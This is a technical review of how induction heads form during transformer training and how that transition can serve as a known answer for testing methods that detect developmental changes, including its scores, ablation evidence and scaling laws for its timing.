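# Induction-head formation as a test of methods for detecting transitions in neural network training

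## Induction heads and what a test of developmental methods requires

An induction head is a part of a language model that continues a sequence which appeared earlier in the same text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" once on a page, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. Transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, have no induction heads when training starts and form them within a short stretch early in training. That stretch is the induction transition, which many papers call a phase change or phase transition.

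Researchers who study how neural networks develop use the induction transition to test their methods. A developmental method takes a series of copies of a model, saved during training, and reports when (and sometimes where) the model's internal structure changed. Most of the changes such a method might report have no independent confirmation, but the induction transition has plenty, so users can tell that a method has failed if it misses the transition or puts it at the wrong time.

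### Loss, training and checkpoints

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. A probability of one half costs 0.69; a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Averaging over many texts while keeping each position in the text separate gives the per-token loss. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use, it is

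$$\ell_k(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_w\big(t^{\,i}_{k+1} \mid t^{\,i}_1,\dots,t^{\,i}_k\big)$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), $n$ for the number of texts, and $t^{\,i}_k$ for the $k$-th token of text $i$.

In each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of $B$ texts, each $C$ tokens long, and makes one small adjustment to the weights to lower the loss. After $U$ steps, the model has processed $U \times B \times C$ tokens. Papers date events in steps, tokens or both, but the same number of steps can correspond to very different numbers of tokens in different runs. With texts of 1,024 tokens, a thousand steps amount to about 16 million tokens at a batch size of 16 and about 524 million at a batch size of 512.

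A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a known point in training. Developmental methods analyze only checkpoints, so the spacing between them limits how precisely a change can be dated. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models on a billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints per run: two in the first million tokens, then one per million up to ten million, one per ten million up to a hundred million, and one per hundred million after that. With this schedule, an event around 60 million tokens can be dated only to within ten million tokens, and one around 350 million only to within a hundred million.

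### Layers and attention heads

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a running sum, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. A layer normally contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, followed by a block called an MLP, which works on each position separately.

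For each position $i$, a head computes a query from the vector there, and a key from the vector at every position up to and including $i$. Where query and key match well, the head assigns a large attention weight $A_{ij}$; the weights for each position add up to one. The head then adds to position $i$ a weighted sum of what it reads at the other positions,

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

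where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head copies. Queries and keys settle where the head reads from; $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it carries across. An induction head has to get both right.

### The induction circuit

Suppose each word is one token, and a text that contains "Mrs Dursley" later reaches "Mrs" again. The model completes the name as follows.

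1. At the position of "Dursley", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one place back, to "Mrs".
2. The previous-token head copies information about "Mrs" into the residual stream at "Dursley". The vector there now encodes both the token itself and the token before it.
3. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the current token.
4. The induction head computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "Dursley" therefore stands for "comes after Mrs" and matches the query, so attention goes to "Dursley".
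5. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the current position and raises its probability of coming next.

Previous-token heads and induction heads form the induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues call the link between them K-composition, because the output of the previous-token head enters the keys of the induction head. The rule does not depend on which tokens fill the two slots, so it works on gibberish and on a surname that never occurred in the training data.

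An ordinary transformer needs two layers for this. In the first layer, the vector at "Dursley" contains only "Dursley" and its position, so no head in that layer can find it by what came before it. A one-layer model can still make crude use of context. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of one-layer models made of attention alone learn associations of the form "A … B, then C", which they call skip-trigrams. Such a model might learn in training that "Dursley" is a plausible successor to "Mrs" and promote it after "Mrs" whenever "Dursley" has occurred earlier in the text, but it would have no such association for an unfamiliar name.

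Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a formal version of this intuition. Their task is to output, for each token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision solves the task on texts of length $n$, then $hmp = \Omega(n)$, so the model's size, measured by this product, must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay constant while $p$ grows only as $\log n$.

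The proof turns the transformer into a one-way messaging scheme. Alice holds $k$ secret bits, and Bob wants one of them but cannot tell her which. They build a text in which her bits alternate with his markers. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants, and the text ends with another question mark. A model that performs induction correctly outputs the wanted bit at that last token. A single attention layer computes this output from sums over positions, so Alice can sum over her own positions and send Bob only the totals, which take about $mp$ bits per head. The bound follows because any one-way scheme needs at least $k$ bits, and $n = 2k+1$. The argument fails with a second layer because the vectors at Alice's positions then already depend on Bob's markers. The theorem does not rule out induction in an enormous one-layer model, but small one-layer models remain a useful control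 because they can learn a good deal about language and cannot form the induction circuit.

Circuits in trained models are less tidy than the five steps. In the small model that *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) examines, the circuit has two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the paper also counts a fifth head, which attends to the current token. The essay *some common confusion about induction heads* adds that a head can match on a run of several tokens instead of just one, and that even in two-layer models the simple circuit doesn't fully explain what these heads do.

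The literature defines induction heads in two ways. Elhage and colleagues identified a two-head mechanism in small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which described the induction transition, was meant to cover large models too. Tracing the mechanism through the weights is much harder in those models, so the paper defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the probability of that token (copying). Heads do this to varying degrees, though Olsson and colleagues report a clear subset that does it far more than chance would predict. A high score in a large model therefore identifies a behaviour under artificial conditions, but does not establish that the two-head mechanism produces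 it or that induction is all the head does on ordinary prose.

### Two scores

Researchers follow the transition mainly with two numbers. One describes the whole model and the other describes a single head.

The in-context learning score measures how much the model gains from having more text to go on. In the notation above, Olsson and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ICL score} = \ell_{500} - \ell_{50}$$

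the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Later tokens are normally easier to predict, so the score is negative, and a more negative score means more use of context. At a score of −0.5 the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.65 times the probability at position 500 that it gives at position 50. The positions are somewhat arbitrary. The 500th token comes near the end of a 512-token text, while by the 50th the language and the type of document are already clear. Readers should check the sign in each paper, since Olsson and colleagues themselves subtract the other way round in one passage.

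Subtracting one loss from the other removes much of what they have in common, such as the model's general competence on short texts. But because the score measures only the difference in loss between two positions, it can change for reasons unrelated to induction heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), the measured gain from context shrank over training in every model because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of late ones. Over the same training, accuracy rose on tasks that the prompt teaches by example. This ability, few-shot learning, is also called in-context learning, and Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, attribute it mainly to a different group of heads.

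The prefix-matching score tests one head at a time. Take a random sequence of $L$ tokens and write it out twice. For each token in the second copy, record how much attention the head pays to the token that followed the same token in the first copy, then average:

$$\text{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} \alpha_h\big(i,\; i-L+1\big)$$

Here $\alpha_h(i,j)$ is the attention of head $h$ from position $i$ to position $j$. The formula is from Aoyama and colleagues, who use $L = 50$. At position 51, where the first token repeats, the score uses the attention paid to position 2. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. The tokens are random so that what the model has learned about which words go together can't help it.

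Papers differ in how they compute the induction score, and sometimes in how they define it. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times. Hoogland and colleagues describe the score as attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Taken literally, that is one position too early and would reward a head that only detects duplicates. To judge whether a method found "the induction heads", a reader needs to know which score was used to identify them.

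### Planted and natural events

If a developmental method indicates a structural change at step 40,000 and nothing else is known about that step, the method's output alone cannot show whether the change is real or an artefact. The loss curve is of limited help. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that total loss combines many abilities that the model may acquire at different times, so a sudden change in one of them can leave the total smooth. They also complain that papers in the field tend to show selected examples, leave out failures and skip simple baselines. Testing methods on a transition that is already known makes each of these habits harder to keep up.

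A researcher can create a test with a known answer by adding a secret trigger phrase to the training data from a chosen step onwards, then checking whether a method detects it. The researcher knows what was added and when, can repeat the test at will, and can train an otherwise identical model without the trigger as a control. However, a planted property may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, because it tends to be sharply separate from the rest of what the model learns, and the person who designs it usually has some idea of what the method can detect.

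A natural event arises in ordinary training, amid everything else the model is learning, and researchers document it with methods other than the one being tested. This is much closer to the conditions in which anyone would want to use a developmental method. However, researchers have to measure when the event happened, and their measurements contain errors. Aoyama and colleagues, for instance, tracked one of their models with four measures and saw all four change abruptly at about the same time. The model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences rose slightly later than the other measures changed, because accuracy improves only once the right token becomes the model's top choice. The "true" date of the transition is therefore a range of training steps.

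Some experiments almost force a circuit to form without building it in. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label. They shuffled the labels for every sequence, so the model could solve the task only by copying a label from the context. This made an induction circuit very likely to form, but training determined when it formed and which heads it used.

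### Five criteria

A method's performance on the induction transition comes down to five things.

1. It detects the event: in a run where the induction circuit forms, the method reports a change.
2. It dates the event: the reported time falls inside the window that independent measurements give, as finely as the checkpoints allow.
3. It names the right heads: the method picks out the previous-token heads and induction heads and leaves the rest alone.
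4. It stays silent when the event is absent: the method reports no induction transition in a run where no induction circuit forms.
5. It does all this without being tuned on the answer: its users fix every setting before they compare its output with the known event.

Detection alone is a weak test. Much changes early in training, and a method that flagged every run at an early checkpoint would detect the transition each time and often date it fairly well. Only runs in which induction heads never form can expose such a method. These include runs of one-layer models and of models trained on very short texts. Aoyama and colleagues found that no induction heads formed when the context was 16 tokens or fewer. A change reported in one of these runs is not necessarily a false alarm, because the model may have formed some other structure at that point, so the tester has to know what else was changing.

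It is hard to build a reliable answer key for testing whether a method names the right heads. Singh and colleagues found that switching off any one induction head except the strongest made almost no difference to accuracy, because the remaining heads compensated. An answer key based on removing heads one by one would therefore omit genuine members of the circuit, and the test would penalize a method for correctly naming them.

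Tuning is the hardest of the five to rule out from a published paper. Hoogland and colleagues divide training into stages at the plateaus in the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights. They then search for changes in structure and behaviour that coincide with the stages. Drawing the boundaries from the coefficient's curve is a safeguard, because the induction scores play no part in placing them. The later search is less constrained, because with enough metrics to choose from, at least one will have changed in almost any stage. According to Barez and colleagues, most of the evidence for this coefficient is also retrospective, and nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened. With induction heads, everyone in the field also knows roughly when to look. A stricter trial would use runs in which the transition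 comes unusually early or late, and would withhold the date from whoever operates the method.

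## The evidence that induction heads form abruptly

Most of the facts used to test detection methods on the induction transition come from a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues. They found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, in every model they trained with more than one layer. They also proposed, more tentatively, that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning lower loss at later positions in a text. The evidence for abrupt formation has held up well, but later experiments have narrowed the proposal about in-context learning. This affects the test because Olsson and colleagues identified the transition by the in-context learning score rather than by the heads.

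### What changes during the transition

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers, each through a single training run. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half with attention only and half with MLPs as well. Another twelve had the same designs but were trained on a dataset of internet books. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights, and the last four were part of an experiment with a modified architecture. The small models trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. The full-scale models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, because the step number doubled from one checkpoint to the next.

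Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the gap widened to about 0.4 nats. The model's advantage in probability at the later position therefore grew from a factor of at most 1.16 to about 1.5. For the large models, this window lies 1–2% of the way through training. The small models changed somewhat sooner, at around 1 to 3 billion tokens.

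The gap then stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion weights. This is odd because large models predict better at every position. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and after that improve about as much as small ones do. They also checked that the result did not depend on the choice of positions 50 and 500. Before the transition, loss fell little beyond about the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept falling at later tokens.

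In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some attention heads rose abruptly to high values. For the small models, the researchers also measured how strongly a head's queries and keys match the current token against what earlier previous-token heads have written. They computed this mainly from the weights, using an example text only to score how consistently each earlier head attends to the previous token. The result agreed well with the prefix-matching score, which ties the behaviour on random tokens to the two-head mechanism, at least in small models.

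The transition also appears in the total loss, which briefly falls faster. Olsson and colleagues call this a bump and report that it is the only place where the loss curve is not convex. The total loss is an average over many tokens, so a single new skill such as arithmetic would barely change it. A visible bump therefore means that predictions changed across many tokens.

To see how predictions changed, the researchers picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded the model's loss on these tokens at every checkpoint, which gave a vector of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce each vector to a point on a plane. The path through successive checkpoints turned sharply during the transition. During this turn, the model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs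 several times in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs", and an induction head would make the same error.

One-layer models never formed induction heads. Their in-context learning scores stayed small, and their loss curves had no bump.

This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the in-context learning score, the bump and the turn in the path all derive from losses on text and would tend to move together whatever caused the change. The prefix-matching scores and the measurement from the weights provide the separate evidence that the new structure is an induction circuit.

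### Could the abruptness be an artefact?

The small models have about 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens, enough to show the shape of the change. The full-scale models' checkpoints are much further apart. Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens, so in the models that kept the same batch size, the next checkpoints came at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, and only the first of these falls within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. A fairly gradual change could look like a jump at that spacing, and Olsson and colleagues warn that two changes coinciding across 15 points in time is weak evidence.

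A later experiment fills much of this gap. For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 210 million tokens. In their ordinary training run, heads' prefix-matching scores still rose suddenly, and 12 of the model's 128 heads passed 0.8. Sparse checkpoints therefore cannot explain why the transition looks abrupt at that size.

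Changes in the training settings are another possible cause. Olsson and colleagues write that the transition does not appear to coincide with any scheduled change. In their small models, however, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, rose until 1.5 billion tokens, well into the transition period. The schedule alone cannot explain the transition, since the small one-layer models had the same schedule and no transition, but it could have influenced the timing.

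The order of the data is a similar concern, because all models trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order. An unusual batch at around 2 billion tokens could in principle have set off a change in all of them at once. However, the transition developed in the same way on the books dataset, and it shifted when the architecture was modified but the data stayed the same. Both results count against this explanation.

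### Smeared keys

The previous-token head is in the circuit so that the key at "Dursley" can carry information about "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues built that step into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ blends the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$\tilde{k}^{\,h}_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is one extra number per head, trained along with the other weights, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is close to 1, the head is nearly an ordinary one. When it is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" is nearly the original key at "Mrs", so a query that matches the "Mrs" key attends to "Dursley" without help from an earlier layer. The values don't change, so the head still copies "Dursley".

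If induction heads drive the transition, smeared keys should let a one-layer model go through it and make a two-layer model go through it sooner. Both predictions were correct when each smeared-key model was compared with a control that had the ordinary architecture and otherwise identical training. The one-layer control never made the jump in in-context learning, and the two-layer control made it later.

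The transition in the one-layer smeared-key model is the best evidence against the main rival explanation, which Olsson and colleagues raise themselves. A model might learn at this point how to make layers work together in general, and induction heads could be just one of many structures that become possible as a result. But the one-layer model has no second attention layer to coordinate with the first, and the transition still occurs, so induction, or something very like it, is enough to produce the jump.

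The smearing experiment doesn't show that induction produces the whole jump in a deep model. It stopped at two layers, and a deep model has room for many other combinations of heads. Smearing also makes any computation that depends on the preceding token easier. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain from context.

### Removing heads

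To ablate a head is to run a trained model without that head's contribution. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times, one head and one checkpoint at a time. Their main procedure has two steps:

1. Run the model normally and record where every head attends.
2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, while forcing all the other heads to attend exactly where they did in the first run.

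The difference in loss between running the model with and without a head is that head's contribution. From the start of the transition to the end of training, removing induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all of the gain from context. The researchers also compared the effect of each ablation on the 10,000 token losses with the change the transition had made to them. Removing an induction head pushed the losses back towards their values before the transition.

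These results are an incomplete answer key because the ablations identify induction heads but not previous-token heads, which are the other half of the circuit. A previous-token head contributes by helping the induction head attend to the right place. The second run holds attention fixed, so the induction head still attends to that place when the previous-token head is ablated, and the procedure doesn't measure that contribution.

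Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the textbook description of both the previous-token head and the induction head in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In two-layer attention-only models, Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution remained. Exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Letting the rule also match on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

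The ablations cover only small models. Each ablation requires running the model on 10,000 texts, and larger models take more compute to run and have more heads to remove. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute for a full set of ablations grows as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of weights. By that formula, a model with 13 billion weights would need about ten thousand times as much compute as one with 13 million.

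Even with unlimited computing power, the results would be harder to interpret in ordinary models. In an attention-only model with fixed attention, the output is close to the sum of the heads' contributions, so removing a head measures its contribution. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, so removing one head may disable the MLP and make that head look more important than it is. Redundancy causes the opposite error, because heads that can substitute for one another all look unimportant. Some results are unexplained even in the small models. In one six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that is not an induction head has an effect similar to reversing the transition.

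### How the authors grade their evidence

Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their case separately for three groups of models:

| Induction heads account for | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| most in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

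The causal evidence comes mainly from the ablations. For the full-scale models, the case that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning rests on timing and on analogy with small models. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also notes that the in-context learning score can stay constant while the mechanisms that produce it change. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so the loss at the 500th must fall equally to maintain the gap between them, and other mechanisms may produce that improvement. The paper presents its argument as stronger for the moment of the transition than for the end of training.

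Anthropic, the AI company where the authors worked, has not released the full-scale models, so outside researchers cannot settle the question by running the missing ablations on them or repeating a training run with the data in a different order. The later evidence comes from other models.

### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

Olsson and colleagues found heads in their largest model that do more than copy text literally. One, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, also attends to the matching word when a sentence appears in English, French and German. Another classifies short phrases such as "July bird" by attending to earlier phrases of the same type, and puts about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Olsson and colleagues take these examples to show only that a wider role for induction heads is plausible.

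In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compare induction heads with a competing candidate, function-vector heads. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples, such as "name the capital of this country". To find these heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples of a task. They then scrambled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the recorded output. A head scores highly if this pushes the model back towards the correct answer.

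Across 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, the top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models they did not overlap at all. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry task information. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely.

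The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures a causal effect on few-shot tasks, whereas the induction score only measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by testing on tasks not used for scoring. They also repeated the ablations, measuring the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This time, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from their different measures.

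In models with fewer than 160 million weights, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either kind of head changed the loss difference no more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues found large effects in their small models. Some of the discrepancy may arise because Yin and Steinhardt replaced each head's output with its average and let attention change, and because all their models had MLPs.

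*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also suggests that MLPs contribute, and that the strongest induction head is only part of the mechanism even for plain copying. The researchers removed that head from each of eight small open models and measured how well the model still completed copied sequences. The effect clearly exceeded that of removing random heads in three models and was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much harm. In the smallest Pythia model, for example, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

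### Training with more copying, and with less

Ablation shows what a finished model relies on, but not whether the model needed induction heads earlier in training to learn something else. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores and lose them later, and they suggest that induction may help models learn the function-vector mechanism. To test that, researchers have to change the training.

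In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction by mixing short snippets into ordinary text. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20, and the snippets were phased out during training. Models with 130 million to a billion weights developed stronger induction heads but did not become reliably better at few-shot tasks. At a billion weights, the best of the altered models averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks, against 24.2 for the model trained on natural text alone. On a set of simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the natural-text model did best.

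Sabry and Belz found that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer reduced few-shot performance more than removing random heads. The relative drop was largest in the natural-text models, which suggests that the extra snippets produced redundant heads. Some of the induction heads also carry task information, and a comparison with random heads cannot separate its effect from that of induction, so this result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's.

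Şahin and colleagues instead suppressed induction, using a training method called HAPAX. It leaves a token out of the loss whenever that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the text, so the model isn't trained to predict "Dursley" at the second "Mrs Dursley". This excluded 31.7% of the tokens in their data. By the end of training, accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than in the ordinary model. As a control, they trained a third model with the same number of tokens left out of the loss, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps it copied with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX, so HAPAX's lower accuracy was due to which tokens it excluded.

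With HAPAX training, the abrupt transition disappeared. Only one head passed a prefix-matching score of 0.8, and high scores emerged gradually over 1,800 steps. Of the ten heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to. The model could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 tasks that required it to produce an answer rather than copy one from the prompt, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinarily trained model 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts whose examples happened to contain the right answer, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and the two models acquired the ability at about the same time. Function-vector heads also still developed, which counts against the idea that a model must go through the induction transition before it can form them.

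HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes induction. At the tokens that remain in the loss, any token that followed the current one earlier in the text is always the wrong prediction. This explains the heads that work against copying, and it makes the HAPAX model unnatural. The accuracies are also low in absolute terms, and the main comparison uses only one run of each kind, though Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in two further runs and in a larger model. The experiment shows that this sort of few-shot learning can develop without the transition, but it doesn't show how much induction heads contribute to it in ordinary training.

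The same experiment shows that the sudden improvement in the in-context learning score mostly reflects better copying. In the ordinary model the score improved suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found. But when Şahin and colleagues recomputed it using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the sudden improvement vanished, and the ordinary model became statistically indistinguishable from HAPAX. The improvement is large on ordinary text because ordinary text contains so much repetition.

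When a task consists entirely of copying, the circuit forms at the same time as the loss improves. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trains a minimal transformer on an artificial task of this kind and shows that its behaviour can be described by 19 numbers. Three of them make up an induction head, and their growth drives the fall in loss. Removing the others either did not affect the head's emergence or sped it up slightly. Results like this support a causal link between induction heads and copying, but they don't test the rest of in-context learning.

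### Which part of the event can serve as ground truth

Only two changes are well established. Within a short stretch of ordinary training, a small set of heads acquires high prefix-matching scores, and the model becomes able to continue a sequence it has never seen before. Researchers can measure both changes directly at every checkpoint, and the prefix-matching scores also show which heads are involved. Few-shot learning should not be one of the known changes used to test detection methods, because it can develop without the transition.

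The in-context learning score can be used to date the formation of induction heads in an ordinary run on ordinary text, where the score and the heads change together. But the score measures how much copying helps on a particular dataset, and it can diverge from the circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw the score stay flat for the rest of training after the transition. In the ordinary run of Şahin and colleagues, many heads reached a peak in prefix matching soon after they formed and then declined. A method that tracks the circuit should detect that decline, while a method that tracks the score should show no change. Evaluating both methods against the same date would hide this difference. It would also let a method based on the loss pass the test by detecting the bump in the loss, without detecting any change in the heads.

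Testing a method that claims to identify specific heads requires more than one measurement to establish which heads are correct. HAPAX shows that a head can match prefixes well and still suppress the token it finds, so the measurements have to cover copying as well as attention. Previous-token heads need a separate test, since neither the prefix-matching score nor the main ablation procedure of Olsson and colleagues identifies them. In some models, the induction head's partner may not be a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head looks up the position at which the current token last occurred and the induction head attends to the position after it. A tester who assumed the standard circuit there would count it as an error when a method correctly identified that earlier head.

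## Training runs that move or prevent the transition

Researchers can train many models from scratch under different settings to learn to predict, before a run starts, when the induction transition will happen. They can also find settings in which it never happens. Most of the evidence on ordinary text comes from Aoyama and colleagues. Experiments on artificial tasks show in more detail which parts of the circuit are slow to form, but their timing results often don't carry over to language models.

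### Predicting the date

Aoyama and colleagues trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million weights on web text. In the main series, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 texts with the context (the length of each text) fixed at 1,024 tokens, then varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch size fixed at 16. All the models had the same vocabulary and peak learning rate.

To date the transition, they fitted three connected straight lines to the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint. The lines follow the flat stretch near zero, the steep rise and the plateau, and the onset is the point where the first two meet. This point can fall between two checkpoints, so it may look more exact than the data allow. It marks the beginning of the rise, while some other studies date the transition by its steepest point or by a threshold.

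With larger batches and longer contexts, the onset came after fewer steps. Each step then processes more tokens, however, and the number of steps did not fall in proportion, so the onset came later when counted in tokens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted this pattern with a regression on 35 models, including six publicly released Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For batch size $B$ and context size $C$, the number of steps before onset is

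$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

Multiplying by $BC$ gives the onset in tokens:

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the steps by about 23% but raises the tokens by about 55%. Model size is not in the law because it had no detectable effect. When the researchers included it, its exponent was −0.003 (p = 0.97).

For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, the calculation is

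$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 16^{0.63} \times 1024^{0.38} \approx 574{,}000 \times 5.74 \times 13.9 \approx 46 \text{ million tokens}$$

or about 2,800 steps.

Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the configurations with two more random seeds each. The following comparison shows their average onsets, converted from steps to tokens.

| Batch size | Context | Predicted onset (million tokens) | Average onset in three runs (million tokens) |
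|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 27 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 60 | 94 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 170 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 407 | 426 |

Four of the predictions are within about 25% of the observed onset. The other two are wrong by roughly a third, which is much more than the variation between seeds in those configurations. These errors are compatible with the correlation of $r = .986$ that Aoyama and colleagues report between predicted and observed tokens. The onsets range from around ten million tokens to several hundred million, so an error of a third barely lowers the correlation. The predicted and observed token counts also both contain the factor $BC$, which is known in advance and raises the correlation. A stricter check is to fit the law on 28 models and predict the number of steps for the other seven. In five such trials, the law explained between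 77% and 93% of the variation.

The predicted date also depends on what counts as the transition. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to three other measures. For the configuration above, the predicted date is about 52 million tokens when the measure is a head's direct contribution to the correct token, about 56 million when it is the correct token's average rank, and about 150 million when it is accuracy at completing repeated sequences. A tester who used accuracy as the reference would judge a method that dated the heads correctly to be much too early.

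Despite these errors, the law allows a useful test. The observed onset ranges from about 800 to about 20,000 steps across the six configurations, so a method that always reports a change at step 1,000 might look accurate in one run but would clearly fail in the others.

### Checks from other experiments

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 127 million weights at a batch size of 8 and a context of 2,048. The law predicts an onset at about 39 million tokens for these settings. Their model formed induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words, or 21 to 42 million tokens, so the heads began to form well before the predicted onset. The prediction is still within the right order of magnitude, although the architecture and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) differed from those of Aoyama and colleagues.

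*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the law. Three models trained with different batch sizes all developed basic copying after about 38,000 steps, though they had processed different numbers of tokens by then. The paper proposes that copying depends on the number of steps and the learning rate. The conflict remains even though the paper measured copying accuracy, which improves later than attention does, because batch size has an even stronger effect in the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to accuracy. The learning rate may explain part of the conflict. Aoyama and colleagues did not vary it in their own runs, so the law may not hold for a run with a very different learning rate.

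The law contains no term for the particular texts that a model sees shortly before the transition, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports leaving them out. The study estimated how much individual training samples influenced the formation of induction heads, and found that the influential samples were spread evenly over training. In one experiment, the heads continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in a 100-step window during the transition. Moving influential samples from much earlier or later in training into that window also promoted the heads. These results make it less likely that an unusual batch of data triggered the transition in all of Olsson and colleagues' models at once.

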